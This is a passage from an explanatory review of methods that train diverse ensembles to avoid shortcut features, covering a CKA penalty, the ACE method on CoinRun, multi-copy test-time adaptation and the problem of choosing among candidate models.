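The gain of 5.9 points over the ordinary ensemble is far larger than the uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 points, although Yunis reports only the best settings. The gain is evidence that features are more diverse across the ensemble, as measured by decodability, but it does not show which features any of the networks used to classify ImageNet photographs.

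The success on ImageNet may not carry over to features that always occur together. Suppose one network's only activation encodes the digit and another's encodes the vehicle, each as 1 or −1. Their CKA is 0 on collages with all four pairings equally common, but 1 on the ordinary training collages, because both networks divide those images into the same two groups. The penalty would then be as large for a vehicle network as for a copy of the digit network, unless the two networks' activations also differed within each class.

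With language models, the penalty gave no benefit. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The average loss was 7.68 for an ordinary ensemble and 7.69 with the penalty, and four modified versions did no better. The activations became less alike, but the gradients of the prediction loss remained very similar. Yunis concludes that training satisfied the penalty without changing what the models predicted. Penalising similar predictions directly did not help either, with losses between 7.66 and 7.69.

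### Smiling faces and coins

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, also combines unlabelled data with diversification. In one demonstration, the labelled images showed smiling faces above a red bar and frowning faces above a blue bar. The company reports that ACE separated facial expression from bar colour, even though colour is a much simpler feature. This is weaker evidence than the collage experiments because it is the company's own account and the method's details are not public.

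In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to an agent that learns to play the video game of the same name. The agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place.

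The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and stored the images from its first 50 steps in each. From these and the training data, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could then compare two pictures of high-scoring situations and pick the one that showed success. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function in place of real rewards.

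| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than random moves to the right, perhaps because it had learned to avoid obstacles. In one level it passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. These results also come from the developers. They did not compare ACE with an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels, so the results do not show how much of the possible improvement ACE achieved.

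The agent that pursued both goals improved without any human choice, because it can collect the coin and then continue to the right. An image classifier can't compromise this way, because it has to choose one label or the other for an image of a zero above a truck.

### Adapting several copies at test time

Unlabelled images can also be useful after training, through *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts a trained network to the images it encounters in use, usually by making its predictions more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that the resulting accuracy can depend on the random seed. They ran an existing method, DeYO, five times on zoom-blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. The final *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the predictions are, was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run,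 but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most accurate run did not have the lowest entropy, so a developer could not have found it by choosing the run with the lowest entropy.

Their remedy adapts several copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and leaves the other layers unchanged. A penalty keeps the copies apart, and the system averages their predictions. One version of the penalty rewards different outputs. Another discourages aligned input gradients, as Teney and colleagues did. (The printed formula for the gradient version has the wrong sign and would reward alignment, but the text describes a penalty.)

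For a vision transformer that adapted to one image at a time, average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage was as follows.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on zoom blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeYO, one copy | 60.6% | 38.4% |
| Several copies, no penalty | 62.2% | 47.2% |
| Several copies, different gradients | 63.1% | 50.7% |
| Several copies, different outputs | 63.4% | 54.8% |

Averaging several copies without any penalty produced more than half of the improvement. Rewarding different outputs added another 1.2 points, over 40% of which came from zoom blur alone. Diversity seems to help most where a single copy is least stable. Blur and noise make features harder to see but do not reverse their relationship with the label, so these gains are weak evidence of whether the copies would avoid a shortcut.

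Shamsi and colleagues don't have to choose a copy because they use averaging, but averaging would not settle a conflict between two rules. If a digit classifier and a vehicle classifier were equally confident about a zero above a truck, their average would be a tie. If the digit classifier were more confident, as the accuracies on the four-part collages suggest it would be, the average would give the digit classifier's answer.

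### Choosing a model needs outside information

If two features always occur together in the training data, more data of the same kind cannot show which one the developer intends the model to use. Teney and colleagues illustrate this with Biased Activity Recognition, where the training photographs pair each activity with a typical place, so the same images and labels could equally well define a place recognition task. They argue that the developer can supply the missing information when selecting a model, by using a small labelled set of unfamiliar images, by using edited images in which only one feature changes, or by having an expert inspect what each model responds to.

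Teney and colleagues mostly leave this selection out of their experiments. They report the model in each set that scores best on the test images, which shows what a perfect choice could achieve. On Biased Activity Recognition, the gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 models from 64.9% to 67.1%. Spectral decoupling reached 67.0%, so the extra diversity gave almost no advantage over it. Averaging the predictions of all 64 models gave 66.1% accuracy with the penalty, up from 63.1%, which they attribute to more complex rules working better on this dataset.

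They also used the test images to set the strength of the penalty, because they found no reliable way to do so without them. A developer would need unfamiliar labelled images for this too.

One of their experiments checked whether the best model was just lucky on its test images. They trained 64 models on photographs, cartoons and sketches, selected the one that did best on paintings, and tested it on horses and people from a separate collection of images. Its area under the curve was 79.7 with the penalty and 74.6 without it. The selected model had therefore learned something that also worked on images not used to select it.

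A larger set of models is more likely to contain a good one but makes the choice harder. With two classes, a label can eliminate at best half of the candidates, so choosing among 64 perfectly consistent rules takes at least six labels. Choosing among imperfect models takes many more. If 64 models each classify 60% of the disputed images correctly and make mistakes independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will be right on 14 or more of 16 labeled images. A developer could easily mistake that model for one that had learned the core feature.

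The number of models also affects what each one learns. Teney and colleagues warn that training too few models may cause one to mix core and spurious features. They also warn that if there are too many, several models may each learn a different part of the core feature, so the developer would have to find a good combination of models instead of selecting one.
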